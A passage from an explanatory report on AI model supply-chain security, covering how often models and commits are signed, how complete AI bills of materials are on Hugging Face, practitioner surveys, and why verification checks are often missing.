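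Outsiders also had trouble checking the few signatures that existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on Hugging Face's own "verified" label because the site did not publish its users' keys. A user who relied on that label would be trusting Hugging Face rather than checking the signature independently.

Signing is more common in ordinary software, but still far from routine. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a collection of public code. Nearly 99% of these signatures used PGP, an older method in which developers manage their own long-lived keys, and only 0.02% belonged to the group that includes Sigstore.

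A smaller study, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025), found correct signatures on 33.27% of 869,437 commits. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website, and about 87% of the correctly signed commits came from the website or from bots. Among the remaining commits, where developers had to set up signing themselves, the rate was 9.65%.

Model-sharing sites have begun to add the same kind of automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has integrated the OMS format. The developers also worked with Google's site Kaggle to build a prototype that signs each model during the normal upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and shows the result to anyone who downloads the model.

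OpenSSF doesn't report what share of models are signed on either site. The old Hugging Face rate is not a substitute, because it covers commit signatures on a different site. A high rate on NGC would also be weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general if most models there came from NVIDIA itself.

### How complete AIBOMs are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, produced AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that collects whatever information a model's page provides and scores the resulting record out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

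That score makes the documentation look better than it is, as the formula shows. For each of five categories, the tool multiplies the share of completed fields by a weight:

score = P · Σ (fields present / fields in the category) · weight

The weights are 20 for required fields, 20 for metadata, 20 for basic information, 30 for the model card and 10 for outside links. P is a penalty for missing important fields. The required fields include a serial number and a format version, so every record got full marks in that category.

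A model with the lowest observed value in every category would get 20, 8, 14.3, 1.8 and 5 points, for a total of 49.1. The 5% penalty for missing important fields reduces this to 46.6, which is also the lowest score in the study. A page that documents almost nothing can therefore score within eight points of the average.

The individual fields are more useful to an auditor:

| Information in the AIBOM | Models | Share |
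|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.4% |

A provenance record needs to identify a dataset's version, the cleaning steps and the rows that the publisher left out, as well as the dataset's name. If staff at Oxford applied their first approval question strictly and had only these records, they would have to pause approval of at least 61% of the models. The true share could be lower, because a publisher may describe the data in a paper or in text that the tool didn't recognise.

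Erfan and colleagues made all the AIBOMs themselves, so their study measures how much a publisher's page can contribute to an AIBOM, but not how many publishers make them or how many users read them before choosing a model.

### What practitioners report

Private companies' practices are harder to observe, and the available surveys and interview studies are small. In September 2025, a research centre backed by the US National Science Foundation brought together ten practitioners from eight organisations for a confidential one-day discussion. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the practitioners said about software supply chains, including AI.

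The practitioners found provenance records hard to use at scale, citing the volume of metadata, the work of replacing signing keys, the need to verify records across several systems and the long life of stored files. Many were still unsure how to interpret the levels of SLSA, a widely used framework for securing software builds. Teams that wanted reproducible builds could rarely achieve them consistently.

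Rahman and colleagues report that some of their ten participants raised the new idea of treating datasets, models and fine-tuning pipelines as parts of the supply chain. Teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks when choosing outside models. Participants also worried that teams under pressure to ship quickly were reviewing code less carefully. These views can help identify obstacles, but ten people are too few to show how common those obstacles are.

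At the centre's meeting a year earlier, all participants agreed that securing the language model supply chain should be a priority. One called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed publisher and had not been tampered with (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). The OMS format has since addressed part of that problem for models whose publishers sign them.

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people recruited through social media and direct contact, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Respondents expressed only moderate concern about a PyTorch script that turned off the restricted loader. The survey measured how safe people felt, which may differ from what they do at work.

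Developers' discussions with each other are a much larger source. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, then analysed 753 of them by hand and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Problems with models and data, such as leaked information or malicious output, often had no concrete solution. Developers offered each other more help with software faults.

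People post in these forums when something has gone wrong, so the discussions underrepresent teams whose checks work. The classifier also makes mistakes, so the total count is less reliable than the analysis of the 753 posts.

### Why so few checks appear

Some checks, such as exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs of training, are absent because they take too much computation. But hashing a base model takes less than a minute, and pinning a model to one version takes a single line of code. If checks were skipped mainly because of the time and work they require, these two would be common.

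The administrative work may matter more than the computing time. Making a signature takes seconds, but somebody has to manage keys or identities for years, decide which signers to trust and investigate each failed verification. The practitioners mostly complained about this kind of work.

Missing tools are a good explanation for gaps in data poisoning checks, because no scanner finds every kind of backdoor, but a poor explanation for gaps in the use of signatures and hashes. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), and large software registries have adopted it. Tools for signing and hashing models also exist, but developers have to look for them.

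Default settings seem to matter a great deal. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets can verify the checksums of downloaded files but does so only if the user asks. Ordinary package managers have audit programs that warn developers about known flaws, but models have nothing as mature. A developer can download a flagged model without seeing the warning on its web page. The high share of automatic signatures on GitHub also suggests that developers accept a check that takes no effort. That comparison doesn't prove cause, since people who use the website may differ from those who don't.

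Unclear responsibility makes the defaults harder to fix. The library offers a safe option, the hosting site publishes a warning, and the developer assumes that one of them has dealt with the problem. Hugging Face and LM Studio likewise left users to vet models for malicious chat templates. A fine-tuned model involves even more parties, including the base model's publisher, the data supplier and the training service. A contract that names who performs each check would help, and so would requiring the results before the final release.

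The lack of a penalty is a plausible explanation but hard to test so far, because the official guidance is only advice and the AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to take effect. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* compared signing rates before and after selected events, including government action on software security. Researchers could do the same for AIBOMs and signatures around December 2027, when some of those duties start. They would need to separate high-risk systems from the rest, because the duties won't cover most fine-tuned models.

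All these explanations apply only if the checks are missing, and for some organisations we don't know that. Anyone can see whether a commit on Hugging Face is signed, but a company may keep a detailed training log and leave it out of its system card. The support firm could hash every file, read 300 rows and replay its whole run without leaving any public record.

A company can also publish a polished AIBOM that nobody has compared with the dataset. To find out whether the checks were done, a customer or regulator has to ask for evidence from a particular release: the signed manifest, the list of rows that reviewers rejected, the steps that an auditor replayed and the results on planted faults. A firm that carried out the checks can produce these within days, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
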